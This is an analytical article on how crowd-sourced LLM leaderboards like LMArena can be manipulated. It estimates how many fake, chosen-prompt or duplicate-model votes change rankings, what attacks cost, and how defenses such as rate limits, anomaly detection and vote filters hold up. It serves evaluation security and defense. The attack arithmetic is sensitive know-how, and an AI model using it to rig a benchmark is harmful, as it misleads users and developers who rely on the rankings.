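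The two papers' removal counts match on three data sets and differ on four. One possible reason is that they treat ties differently. Huang, Shen and colleagues give ties no weight in their basic model, while Oyarhoseini and colleagues count a tie as a win for each side. This changes the scores slightly, which could be enough to change the removal count from two to five when the top two models are almost level. Neither paper's fit includes the reweighting in *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's live leaderboard.

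Ties can't explain the basketball result, though, because NBA games don't end in ties. The search itself must account for some of the difference. Both studies rank the votes using the original scores and take as many as they need from the top, so either can miss a smaller set. Where the data and the fit are the same, the lower count is better, because a new fit confirmed that so few votes are enough.

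The figure of 179 removals on WebDev Arena looks especially doubtful, because the same study needed only 12 reversals there. When two models have equal scores, the fit predicts that each wins half of their battles. Reversing one of the leader's wins over the runner-up then has the same effect as removing two such wins or adding two wins for the runner-up, as on the board with two models. Reversing a vote against a third model never closes the gap by more than reversing one of these wins. If 12 reversals are enough, about 24 removals should be too, provided that the leader has that many wins over the runner-up. The 18 removals that Huang, Shen and colleagues found fit this estimate well.

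The same arithmetic casts doubt on the three entries where the search found no successful additions. On Vision Arena, 25 reversals changed the leader, so about 50 added votes for the runner-up over the leader should also change it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues allowed additions of up to 5% of the data, or almost 1,500 votes, and the search still failed. They label these rankings "robust", but more likely the search selected its additions poorly. It takes candidates from a fixed list, which may prevent it from adding the most effective vote more than once. The nine additions on Chatbot Arena are probably also more than needed, since three reversals correspond to about six additions.

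The researchers also ran a version in which the higher-rated model had to win every added battle. Nine added battles also changed the leader in this version. So choosing which models meet can be enough to swap two close rivals, even if there are no upsets.

### Statistical leads and random changes

All the counts so far are for rank by points, where a lead of any size is enough. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower model must overtake its neighbor by enough that their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On the Chatbot Arena data, for example, swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place took two removals by points and 19 under the stricter test. The number of reversals needed rose from one to 12, and the number of additions from two to 26. The researchers chose the place on each board where the stricter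 test was easiest to meet, so these are not estimates for the top of the ranking.

Huang, Shen and colleagues used a looser test based on intervals, which counted a change whenever a model joined or left the group that shares first place. This took 29 removals on Chatbot Arena, compared with two when ranking by points, and 160 on WebDev Arena, compared with 18. On Search Arena, it took 25 removals by intervals and 61 by points. A model can join the leading group as soon as its interval touches the leader's, which may take fewer votes than overtaking the leader. Publishing intervals therefore gives some protection against tiny changes, but how much depends on what counts as a change.

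Random changes have far less effect than chosen ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of nine data sets, deleting a random 1% of the votes each time. On eight of the data sets, the leader never changed. On the ninth, the Chatbot Arena data with human voters, the leader stayed the same in 77% of the trials. When they deleted only 0.1% of the votes, or about 57, it stayed the same in 97%.

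The leader changed in 23 runs because its lead was so narrow that losing 575 ordinary votes could reverse it by chance. These changes did not depend on the two special votes, since a random 1% sample contains both only about once in 10,000 tries. The worst-case count doesn't measure this risk, because it describes the most damaging votes in the file and not how likely anyone is to pick them.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues found a similar contrast when they measured the order of the whole board with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Thirty random changes left tau close to 1. Thirty chosen reversals lowered it to about 0.985, which means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs on the 64-model board changed order. Even in the worst case, a few dozen votes swap some close neighbors and leave most of the ranking unchanged.

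### From worst-case votes to battles

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, distinguish attackers who alter data after it is collected from those who can only add new comparisons during collection. They consider the first kind of attack impractical in most settings because nobody can change the result of a finished match. A visitor to an arena leaderboard can only attack in the second way, and the site chooses which two models they compare.

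The only worst-case count relevant to such an attacker is therefore the nine added votes, and even that assumes the attacker can choose which two models to vote on. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs. If all nine votes had to come from battles between the same two models, and the site drew every pair equally often, the attacker would need to open about 18,000 battles on average, though 12,000 or 24,000 would not be unusual. For six votes, the average would be about 12,000.

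This calculation assumes that the attacker recognizes both models every time, votes only when the two meet, and faces no new honest votes in the meantime. The second assumption makes the attack look much harder than it is, because votes in other battles can also narrow the gap. If all pairs have met about equally often, a vote for the runner-up over the leader raises one score and lowers the other by about 0.5 each, in arbitrary units, so the gap narrows by about 1. If the leader instead loses to a third model that it had a 75% chance of beating, the leader's score falls by 0.75 and the runner-up's is not directly affected, so the gap narrows by three quarters as much.

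Twelve such losses would then have the same effect as nine votes on the named pair. The leader appears in one battle in 32, so the attacker would need to open about 380 battles. Real boards don't pair models evenly, and GPT-4-1106-preview had more battles than any other model in this file, which makes its score harder to move. The true figure could easily be several times higher, but it would still be far below 18,000.

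These low numbers apply to a dataset of 57,477 votes in which the top two models were nearly tied. The target-only attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took 322 votes to move the model one place, used a dataset 29 times as large.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to a visitor's situation. The attacker saw one pair of models at a time and could vote for either, declare a tie or move on to the next pair. The attacker tried to push a model across one place in the ranking, with places drawn from the top, middle and bottom of each board. Their method took about 74 actions on average, against about 92 for a form of every-battle voting, and each run ended after at most 120 pairs. The attacker again knew which models were in each pair, and the average includes the two sports data sets.

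## Does the damage depend on how many honest votes exist?

The counts so far of fake votes needed to change the order on Arena's text board come from files of about 55,000 to 1.7 million votes, while the live board has over nine million. Applying these counts to the live board requires a rule for how the number of fake votes needed grows with the number of honest ones. None of the studies derives a general rule, but simple arithmetic gives one for a board with two models, and much of it also applies to boards with hundreds.

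### Two models

If the leader has won a share $p$ of $n$ honest votes, its lead over the runner-up is

$$pn-(1-p)n=n(2p-1)$$

If the runner-up receives as many fake votes as the leader's margin in honest votes, the two tie, and one more fake vote reverses the order. A leader with 51% of 10,000 honest votes is ahead by 5,100 to 4,900, so about 200 fake votes are enough. On Arena's scale, 51% corresponds to a gap of seven points, which was the gap between first and second place in November.

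If the leader keeps winning 51% of the votes as they accumulate, its lead grows in proportion, to 2,000 votes at 100,000 and 20,000 at a million. The attacker therefore always needs fake votes equal to the same percentage of the honest votes, here 2%. For small gaps, that percentage is about 0.29% for each rating point between the two models.

But part of any lead is luck. If the two models are equally good, each honest vote moves the lead by one in a random direction, and after $n$ votes one model will typically be ahead by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. That is a lead of 100 after 10,000 honest votes and 1,000 after a million. The attacker still needs more fake votes as the board grows, but they fall from about 1% of the honest votes to 0.1%.

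| Honest votes | Equally good models, typical lead | Steady gap of 1 point | Steady gap of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 3 (0.29%) | 20 (2%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 29 (0.29%) | 200 (2%) |
| 100,000 | 320 (0.3%) | 290 (0.29%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,900 (0.29%) | 20,000 (2%) |

Most real pairs of models differ a little, so one model's lead over the other comes mostly from luck at first and mostly from the true difference as votes accumulate. That shift takes about 2,500 votes when the true gap is seven points and about 120,000 when it is one point.

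If a board requires a statistically clear lead, the attacker has to cancel the existing lead and build a new one of about $2\sqrt{n}$ votes, which is 200 at 10,000 votes and 2,000 at a million.

A huge number of votes can establish a lead beyond doubt and still leave it easy to reverse. At a million votes, a share of 51% gives a lead twenty times larger than luck would typically produce, yet fake votes equal to 2% of that total would cancel it. Broderick, Giordano and Meager found the same pattern in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which introduced the method that Huang, Shen and colleagues later adapted for leaderboards. Standard errors shrink as a sample grows, but the share of the data one must remove to overturn a result depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in individual observations, and that noise doesn't shrink. In a large randomized trial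 of Medicaid, the American public health insurance program, removing less than 1% of the sample could reverse some results.

A theorem about ordinary elections gives the same two growth rates. In *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, Xia (2012) considered elections with a fixed set of candidates and voters who draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. For almost all common voting rules, as the number of voters $n$ grows, the smallest number of added, removed or changed votes that achieves the manipulator's goal is almost certain to be zero, proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, proportional to $n$, or infinite. It is zero if the favored candidate has already won, and infinite if no number of the permitted changes would help.

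The theorem doesn't give the constants or predict which case will occur, and Xia expects it to work best with few candidates and many voters. An arena leaderboard has hundreds of candidates and keeps adding more, and its voters compare two at a time. So the theorem makes it more plausible that the two-model result holds for larger boards, but doesn't prove that it does.

### Hundreds of models

With many models, the total number of votes on the board matters less than the number of votes for the model under attack. Oyarhoseini and colleagues give a formula for how one added vote changes all the scores. If we simplify it by holding every other model's score fixed, a vote in one of the target's battles changes the target's score by approximately

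$$\frac{y-p}{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the target's predicted chance of winning that battle, and the sum runs over all its honest battles. If the target has fought $N$ evenly matched battles, the sum is $N/4$, and a fake win raises its score by $2/N$. On Arena's scale that is about $347/N$ points. Moving the target by one point therefore takes about 0.29% of its own honest votes, the same percentage as on a board with two models.

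The rule assumes that a model wins about half its battles, but few models do. If a model wins two thirds of them, another win is expected and moves its score less, so raising the score takes about a third more votes than the rule suggests. Lowering it takes about a third fewer, because a loss is less expected and moves the score more.

We can check the rule against Arena's published margins of error, because the same sum determines how precise a score is. For $N$ evenly matched battles, the 95% margin should be about $681/\sqrt{N}$ points. The table compares this prediction with the published margins for a small text board from December 2025, a category board and the main text board.

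| Model | Its honest votes | Arena's margin | Margin from the rule | Fake votes per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small board, 1st place | 179 | ±47 | ±51 | 0.5 |
| Category board, 1st place | 605 | ±25 | ±28 | 2 |
| Main text board, 1st place | 4,273 | ±10 | ±10 | 12 |
| Main text board, 2nd place | 20,779 | ±5 | ±5 | 60 |
| Main text board, 6th place | 84,375 | ±3 | ±2 | 243 |

The predicted margins are close to the real ones for such a crude formula, even though Arena also corrects for style and weights its battles. The weighting may explain why the model with the most votes has a wider margin than predicted.

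The attacker also has to open battles until the target appears, and the number of battles needed does depend on the total number of votes on the board. If a site draws evenly from $M$ models, the attacker has to open about $M/2$ battles for each fake vote, and an average model has $2n/M$ honest votes. Multiplying the two cancels $M$, so an attack that needs fake votes equal to 1% of an average model's votes requires opening battles equal to about 1% of all the votes on the board.

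The same applies to every-battle voting, because the attacker's votes are spread over all the models as the honest ones are. If the score gaps are similar, the percentage of all votes that must be fake to change the order carries over from a small board to a large one.

### The simulated attacks as shares

The target-only simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues all used the same file and attack method, but the targets' own vote totals ranged from 2,443 to 77,509. The shares below are the number of fake votes needed to raise a target one place, divided by its honest votes.

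| Model and move | Fake votes | Its honest votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 20,071 | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 77,509 | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 4th to 3rd | 1,236 | 19,307 | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 47,703 | 0.7% |
| FastChat-T5-3B, 126th to 125th | 150 | 4,304 | 3.5% |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, 127th to 126th | 213 | 3,334 | 6.4% |
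| Dolly-v2-12B, 128th to 127th | 211 | 3,484 | 6.1% |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 128th | 126 | 2,443 | 5.2% |

The four low-ranked models needed an average of 175 fake votes, compared with 789 for the four near the top. But they needed more as a share of their own votes, 5.3% compared with 2.9%. The low-ranked models' shares may be slightly too high, because the program checked the ranks only about once every 16 fake votes. That could raise LLaMA-13B's share by as much as 0.6 percentage points, too little to explain the difference.

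The bottom four models needed fewer fake votes because they had about a twelfth as many honest votes as the top four, so each fake vote moved them further. They needed larger shares probably because their score gaps were wider. A fake win for a weak model is usually an upset and has a stronger effect than a fake win for a strong one, so with equal gaps the weak models should have needed a smaller share. The wider gaps are inferred from the vote counts, because Huang, Nasr and colleagues don't list the scores.

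Raw counts of fake votes can be misleading. LLaMA-13B needed fewer fake votes to rise 50 places than GPT-4o needed to rise from third to first, but its fake votes equaled 53% of its honest votes, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4o.

Neighboring models are a better test because the gap is the same whether an attacker raises the lower one or lowers the higher one. Pushing GPT-4o below GPT-4o mini took two and a half times as many fake votes as pushing GPT-4o mini above it. As shares of each model's honest votes, the two attacks took 4.0% and 6.4%, a ratio of only 1.6. The shares are closer together than the fake-vote counts in seven of the eight neighboring pairs that can be compared this way. The number of honest votes a model has therefore explains some, but not all, of the difference between the counts.

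### Larger and smaller files

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether the number of fake votes needed grows in proportion to the total number of votes. They made datasets between 25% and 200% of the size of their original data, let the attacker control votes equal to about 10% of each, and recorded the largest gain in places. If the growth is proportional, that gain should be the same at every size. For both of their methods of every-battle voting, the line through the results was nearly flat, with a slope not significantly different from zero. They concluded that the number of fake votes needed grows roughly linearly, so a larger leaderboard is safer, but only in proportion to its size.

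For files larger than the original, the sampling method almost guaranteed the result. The researchers had no more votes, so they drew existing battles again, which keeps the models' win rates and the gaps between them about the same. In the extreme case, duplicating every honest and fake vote leaves the Bradley–Terry scores unchanged. A real leaderboard that doubles in size collects new votes, which can narrow a gap that was partly due to luck.

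The smaller files are more informative, because leaving out votes does let luck change the gaps. But they cover only a fourfold range of sizes, over which linear growth would multiply the number of fake votes by four and square-root growth by two. The statistical test is also weak evidence for a flat line, since a few noisy points can hide a real slope. Reporting a range of plausible slopes would show how much growth the data can rule out.

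Fake votes equal to 10% of the file can move a model past many rivals, even across gaps much too wide to be due to chance. For gaps that wide, the two-model calculation predicts that the number of fake votes needed grows linearly with the number of honest votes, and the experiment supports that prediction. The experiment doesn't show how the number grows when two neighboring models are almost tied.

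Fleisig and colleagues also tried attacks that don't depend on false votes. In one, the attacker asks questions that suit the target. In another, the attacker enters copies of a model that tends to beat the target's rivals but lose to the target. Both attacks became slightly more effective as the files grew, and these slopes did differ significantly from zero. The researchers warn that this trend may depend on how many prompts or models a board has for each vote.

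In Fleisig and colleagues' regression, crowding just above the target model best predicted how many places it gained, and the target's own votes mattered much less. The coefficient is 0.355 for crowding and −0.064 for the target's total number of battles. The minus sign fits the calculation above, since models with more battles gained less. The paper doesn't explain the units, but each model had thousands of battles, so these coefficients only make sense if the factors are on a common scale.

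Honest votes may still matter. The regression compares models on one board of fixed size, so it can't show what happens when the whole board grows. Every-battle voting also lowers rivals' scores, so the target's own record matters less than in target-only voting. The regression predicts places gained, which depend on crowding as well as on the change in score.

Worst-case counts from different boards also give no sign that leaders are harder to displace in larger files when the gaps differ. Huang, Shen and colleagues examined nine data sets, ranging from 278 tennis matches to 109,892 basketball games. The rank correlation between a data set's size and the number of removals needed to displace its leader, calculated from their published counts, is −0.35. With only nine data sets, this negative correlation could easily be chance. Huang, Shen and colleagues also argue that small samples alone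 can't explain the fragile lead in the Chatbot Arena file, because both leading models had been in many battles.

### The main text board

Arena's November text board had about 90 times as many votes as Fleisig and colleagues' file, but also nearly eight times as many models. Each vote compares two models, so the average model had about 43,000 votes on the board and about 3,600 in the file. For a target-only attack across the same score gap, an average model would need about 12 times as many fake votes on the board, rather than 90 times.

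When an attacker votes in every battle, the number of fake votes needed does grow with the number of honest votes. In Fleisig and colleagues' dataset, the attacks that raised many models two or three places used up to 2% as many fake votes as honest ones. On the text board, 2% would be about 185,000 votes. The researchers expect their results to apply directly to boards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for code and search, and expect the text board to require more fake votes. Their percentage is therefore a better guide to this kind of attack on the live board than their raw number of votes. The number of places gained could still differ, because the text board has many more models.

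Total votes also overstate how much safer a board becomes as it grows. Huang, Nasr and colleagues used 1.7 million votes covering 129 models, or about 26,000 votes per model. The November board had 5.5 times as many votes but only about 1.7 times as many per model, because most of the added votes went to new models. Even the 1.7 figure is slightly too high, since Arena's total includes battles with models no longer listed.

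Among the top fifteen models in November, the average gap between neighbors was 2.4 points. By the rule above, closing that gap would take fake votes equal to about 0.7% of a model's own votes, or roughly 300 for a model with 43,000 votes.

### New models and small boards

An average hides the models with few votes, which are the easiest to move. On the version of the text board that lists votes for each model, the leader had a score of 1,526 and only 4,273 votes. The runner-up was four points behind with 20,779 votes. Raising the runner-up by four points would take about 240 fake votes, while lowering the leader by the same amount would take about 50. The board's nine million votes offer almost no protection here, because most of them were for other models.

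If the site drew evenly from all 427 models, the attacker would still have to open more than 10,000 battles to get the leader in 50 of them. The real number could be much lower because, as Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out, a site is more likely to show a newly released model. But honest votes on that model also arrive faster, so the attacker has less time before each fake vote loses most of its effect.

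At least one of the boards nearly always has a new model. Arena announced additions on each of the four days from 13 to 16 October 2026, including eight models for its search board in one day. A new model can also enter near the top, where its position attracts the most attention, long before it has as many votes as its rivals.

Category boards have a similar problem because they use only the votes on one kind of prompt, so even well-established models may have few votes there. On the category board in the table, the leader had 605 votes and a lead of 19 points. Canceling that lead would take about 33 fake losses for the leader or about 160 fake wins for the runner-up, which had 2,927 votes. An attacker can choose prompts that belong to the category, so every fake vote counts on that board.

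The most extreme example is the small board from December 2025, where the leader had 179 votes and was one point ahead. By the rule, a single fake loss would lower the leader's score by about two points, probably enough to change first place. A single honest vote against the leader would have had the same effect.

The effect of a fixed number of fake votes shrinks as honest votes arrive. Suppose the text board's leader has 4,273 honest votes and an attacker lowers its score by four points with 50 fake losses. Once the model has ten times as many honest votes, those 50 losses lower its score by only about 0.4 points. Keeping the score four points down would take about 450 more fake losses, so the attacker would have to keep adding about 12 for every 1,000 new honest votes.

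## What protects a live leaderboard, and has one been attacked?

The simulated attacks assume that the site counts every fake vote. A live site can limit how much one visitor does, discard suspicious votes or make voting more expensive. None of these defenses makes an attack impossible, so the main question is how much each one adds to the cost of an attack.

### Accounts and money

Huang, Nasr and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

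$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

$N$ is the number of actions the attacker needs, and $m$ is the number the site allows per account. The first term is the number of accounts needed, $N/m$ rounded up, times the price of an account. The second is the cost of the actions, and the third is the cost of building a program that recognizes the target model. On a site without defenses, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so only the third term matters, which the researchers estimate at a one-time $440.

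A site can limit battles or votes per account, and the number of accounts an attacker needs depends heavily on which it limits. Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one place took 18,000 battles in the simulation, only 322 of which led to a vote. With a limit of 100 battles per account, the attacker would need 180 accounts. With a limit of 100 votes per account and no limit on battles, four would be enough. An attacker who voted in all of 5,000 battles would need 50 accounts under either limit.

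The limit of 100 is an assumption. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing it on ordinary users, for example on their median number of queries. The average user in their data had cast 3.5 votes, so a limit near normal use could be far below 100. At four votes per account, 322 votes would take 81 accounts, but the site would also lose votes from its most active honest users. A daily limit would restrict both those users and a patient attacker less. At 100 battles a day, a single account could open 18,000 battles in 180 days, although new honest votes would dilute the early fake ones.

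Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive, because each one needs its own email address, phone number or social media profile. Honest visitors usually have one of these already, but an attacker needs many. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider a login requirement the most effective way to make accounts expensive, but they did not measure its effect, and they warn that people may use the site differently if they are no longer anonymous. Bot checks such as CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs, instead raise the cost of each action.

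A site can also ignore votes on prompts that someone has used before. The researchers estimate that writing a new prompt and training the recognition program on it would cost about $2.20 per interaction. At that price, the 18,000 interactions would cost $39,600, and the 206,000 needed to move Claude to first place would cost about $453,000. These totals are probably too high, because the recognition program that Min and colleagues built could still raise models in the ranking on unfamiliar prompts. An attacker might therefore not have to pay for new training each time.

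### Looking for unusual voters

Some defenses look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. The test by Huang, Nasr and colleagues uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to vote for each model. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of a user's whole record:

$$L=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid\text{honest})$$

The program then simulates many honest users who cast the same number of votes as the account. It flags the account if fewer than 1% of them have a voting record as unlikely as the account's.

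At that threshold, the test will also flag up to 1% of honest users, or almost 4,800 people in a file with 477,322 users. It will rarely flag accounts that have cast only three or four votes, because so short a record is rarely unusual enough. Strict limits on votes therefore weaken the test to some extent, because they force an attacker to use more accounts, each with fewer votes to test.

The test identified simulated attackers who always voted for the target and chose at random in other battles. Min and colleagues found that it also worked against attackers who voted in every battle based on the full record of past votes, but much less well against those who relied on public scores. Voters who adapt can evade the test, which caught one adapted attack only about 20% of the time. That attack kept more than 85% of its gain.

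Min and colleagues also tried a simpler rule. If a user abstained or declared a tie in too many battles in a row, the site discarded that user's next 200 votes. Even with a limit of 100 battles, the rule removed 80% of the gain from target-only voting when the attacker abstained in all other battles. If a board draws its 129 models equally often, such an attacker will go 100 battles in a row without seeing the target about one time in five, while few honest visitors would probably open 100 battles without picking a winner. Fleisig and colleagues likewise recommend that sites stop people from viewing many battles without voting. The rule offers little protection against every-battle voting, in which the attacker rarely abstains.

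### Publishing altered scores

An attacker can use the public scores as a guide, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested the effect of adding random noise to the scores before publication. Honest visitors judge the answers in front of them, so small errors in the scores should not affect their votes. People who vote according to the published scores will reproduce the errors, and the site can look for that pattern because it knows the true scores.

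More noise made attackers easier to detect but moved more models out of their correct ranks. This would be a serious problem at the top of Arena's text board, where the average gap between neighbors in November was 2.4 points. If the noise had a standard deviation of three points, two models with that gap would appear in the wrong order about 29% of the time.

Altered scores also conflict with open data, because anyone with all the votes can calculate the true scores. LMArena's former *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to release all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, promises only a fraction of the data. That gives attackers less information, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the votes for signs of manipulation.

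### Filtering out unlikely votes

A filter can judge each vote separately, so the number of accounts the attacker uses makes no difference. Min and colleagues discarded any vote in which the losing model's predicted chance of winning was above a set threshold. The table shows how many places the target still gained on average.

| Discard the vote if the loser's chance of winning was above | Target-only voting, abstaining otherwise | Every-battle voting, full record | Every-battle voting, public scores only |
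|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Under the strictest filter, every-battle voting still gained 6 to 7 places, compared with about 10 without a filter.

The filter would be even less useful at the top of a leaderboard. On Arena's scale, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 147 points, and the top fifteen text models in November were within 34 points of each other. The filter would therefore accept every fake vote between two of them.

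The filter would discard honest votes between models that are further apart. If one model really beats another 75% of the time, the filter removes the other 25% of votes, so the weaker model appears never to win. A site that used the filter permanently would exaggerate the differences between strong and weak models unless it corrected for the missing votes.

### What Arena does

Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the platform about the weakness in August 2024. The platform already had rate limits, a system for detecting malicious users and bot protection from Cloudflare. When the researchers published their results in January 2025, the platform's team was adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA. The old LMArena policy lists Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many users, as a particular concern.

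Arena's changelog lists several relevant changes since then. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently to all votes. This barely changed the rankings, but Arena warned that scores could shift more on boards with few votes. In March, it limited voting on its video boards to the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, other members of its Discord community could vote on the same videos, so a group could have agreed on which ones to support.

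Current limits on individual voters are less clear. Min and colleagues mention a daily limit on votes from one internet address as an existing remedy, while Arena tells users they may vote as often as they like. Both could be true if the limit is high. Arena offers accounts on its front page but doesn't say there that voting requires one. The changelog also doesn't give how many votes the filter for anomalous users removes. Without that number, or a test with planted fake votes, outsiders can't tell how many attacks the filter would stop.

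The current policy requires a model to collect at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. This rules out the most fragile cases, such as a leader with 179 votes. But by the rule of 0.29% of a model's votes per point, about three fake votes would still move a model with 1,000 votes by one point. Arena also shows new and leading models more often than others, so they collect both honest and fake votes faster.

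### Has anyone rigged the votes?

Arena reported in a note published with Huang, Nasr and colleagues' January 2025 paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. Its changelog for August 2025 to October 2026 has no mention of coordinated voting. Arena introduced its filter for anomalous users to remove arbitrary votes, which careless visitors also cast, so the filter isn't evidence of an attack.

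At least one person has claimed to have rigged the ranking. People can bet online on which company's model will lead it, and in a forum post, this person described manipulating votes to win such bets. Readers put the profit at $10,000 to $15,000, and the forum later removed the post. The platform responded that a simple script could not get past its defenses, that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes, and that it would publish a test showing that this kind of attack fails. Critics noted that the platform had not claimed to have found and blocked these particular votes. The story remains unconfirmed, and even proof of the winnings wouldn't confirm it, because the model that was bet on might have led anyway.

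Betting gives more people a reason to cheat. A bettor doesn't need a connection to an AI company, and the false ranking only has to last until the bet is settled. A filter that removes the fake votes a week later would correct the leaderboard, but too late to affect the bet.

The lack of confirmed attacks is some evidence against large, crude ones, because Arena would probably notice thousands of nearly identical votes from one address, but it is very little evidence against small ones. If the 322 votes that raised Claude by one place were spread over a hundred accounts, each account would cast about three. An attack of that size could succeed and leave no public trace.

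Researchers have not tried a full attack on the live ranking, which Fleisig and colleagues ruled out for ethical reasons. Min and colleagues tested one step on the real site, identifying which model wrote an answer, without casting votes that would affect the ranking. Their program correctly identified the model behind 328 of 360 answers from three models. It is unknown whether Arena would have counted fake votes based on those identifications.

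In a better-documented attempt to influence the ranking, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for the leaderboard. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Meta had acknowledged doing so. The attempt involved no fake votes, and a check for them would have found nothing wrong, because visitors could sincerely prefer that version's answers.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

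Checks for fake votes would also miss the two attacks by Fleisig and colleagues that rely on sincere votes. Users can write prompts that suit the target model and then vote for whichever answer they think is better, without knowing which model wrote it. The collection of prompts then no longer reflects what people normally ask.

The researchers tested this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding up to 10,000 copies of existing battles in that language. Some models rose 15 places. Reka Core, for example, went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts changed some rankings.

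These gains are probably overestimates. The researchers picked the best of about 40 languages for each model, and a language needed only 20 battles to qualify. A model can do well in 20 battles by luck, and copying those battles thousands of times makes the luck look like real strength. New prompts in Hungarian would produce different results, many of them less favorable. In a second test, Fleisig and colleagues grouped the prompts by whether they involved, for example, mathematics or creativity, and the largest gain was 14 places. Those groups are probably much larger than the rare-language groups, which would make the second result more convincing.

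As a defense, they suggest sorting prompts into groups and weighting each group equally. Submitting many Hungarian prompts would then not increase Hungarian's total weight. However, a language with 20 honest battles would count as much as English, so a handful of fake votes in that language could have a large effect. A site would probably need a minimum size for each group, or weights between equal and proportional to group size.

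### Extra models and copies

The other method is to enter copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Each copy brings the target more wins and the rivals more losses, even though every vote is honest. For each target, Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of the model that helped it most. Most targets gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to fourth. When the researchers combined extra models with chosen prompts, the largest gain was 45 places. They know of no protection against either method.

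Normal releases can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Including or leaving out one family of models moved the others by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random also moved some models, so noise explains part of the change, but not all of it.

A company can also benefit from entering copies of its own model, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show. Each copy collects its own votes and so has its own random error, and the company gets credit for the luckiest one. Hays and colleagues compare the copies to lottery tickets. If $n$ companies each enter one equally good model, each has a $1/n$ chance of coming first. A company that enters $k$ copies raises its chance to

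$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}$$

With ten companies, entering ten copies instead of one raises the chance from 10% to 53%.

They also proved a more general result for models that differ in quality. An extra copy helps if the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, provided the board has enough models and enough votes for each pair. Two versions saved at different points in the same training run would work almost as well as identical copies.

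To estimate the effect on real boards, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true ones and simulated new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger on boards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts, because luck matters more when there are fewer votes. Models with many close rivals also gained more, and fake votes were more effective for them too.

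LMArena has argued that luck of this kind has only a small effect. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, researchers entered identical copies of a model and found that one ranked several places above another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* noted that the two scores, 1,069 and 1,054, had overlapping confidence intervals. It also calculated that a company that tests 50 versions and picks the best gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and argued that new votes soon erase this advantage.

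A rough calculation from the margins of error gives about 14 points, so the platform's figure is plausible. An 11-point difference changes a model's chance of winning a battle by less than two percentage points, but given the gaps at the top of the November board, it would move a model four or five places. If a model was first tested anonymously, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the public release.

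Arena lists only models that are generally available and lets companies test several versions before release. A ban on copies would be hard to write because companies often list closely related versions for ordinary reasons. In July 2026, for instance, Arena added Claude Opus 5 at two settings on the same day.

Hays and colleagues therefore propose a system that doesn't require the site to recognize copies. Each company ranks its own models in advance. If a model scores higher than one its company ranked above it, the site lowers its score to match. If a company submits two copies of a model, the one ranked first keeps its own score and the other can't exceed it, so the second copy gives the company no extra chance at a high score. If companies rank their models correctly, this adjustment can't increase the largest error in the scores.

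The obvious risk is that a company gets its own ranking wrong or has a reason to misreport it. A company hoping to lead among models that anyone can download might rank its downloadable model above a better one that isn't downloadable. An unlucky score for the better model then couldn't pull down the downloadable one. Hays and colleagues suggest a version that uses the company's ranking only when two models' confidence intervals overlap, so that votes decide the order once there are enough of them to separate the models.

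### Changing the weight of a win

Fleisig and colleagues tried to weaken the effect of extra models by changing the scoring. In the ordinary Borda count, every step up a voter's list adds the same number of points. In a variant called the harmonic or Dowdall count, first place is worth 1 point, second 1/2 and third 1/3, so the order near the bottom hardly matters. In the Pacific, Kiribati uses the ordinary count in some elections and Nauru uses the variant. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies that found strategic voting and extra candidates to be effective in Kiribati and much less effective in Nauru.

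For leaderboards, they first order the models by their head-to-head results. They then multiply the wins of the model in place $r$ by

$$w_r=(1-\beta)+\frac{\beta}{r}$$

and fit the Bradley–Terry scores as usual. If $\beta$ is 0, every win counts fully and nothing changes. The researchers found that 0.75 gave the best compromise. At that value, a win by the first-placed model counts as 1, a win by the second as 0.625, and a win by the last of 55 models as 0.26.

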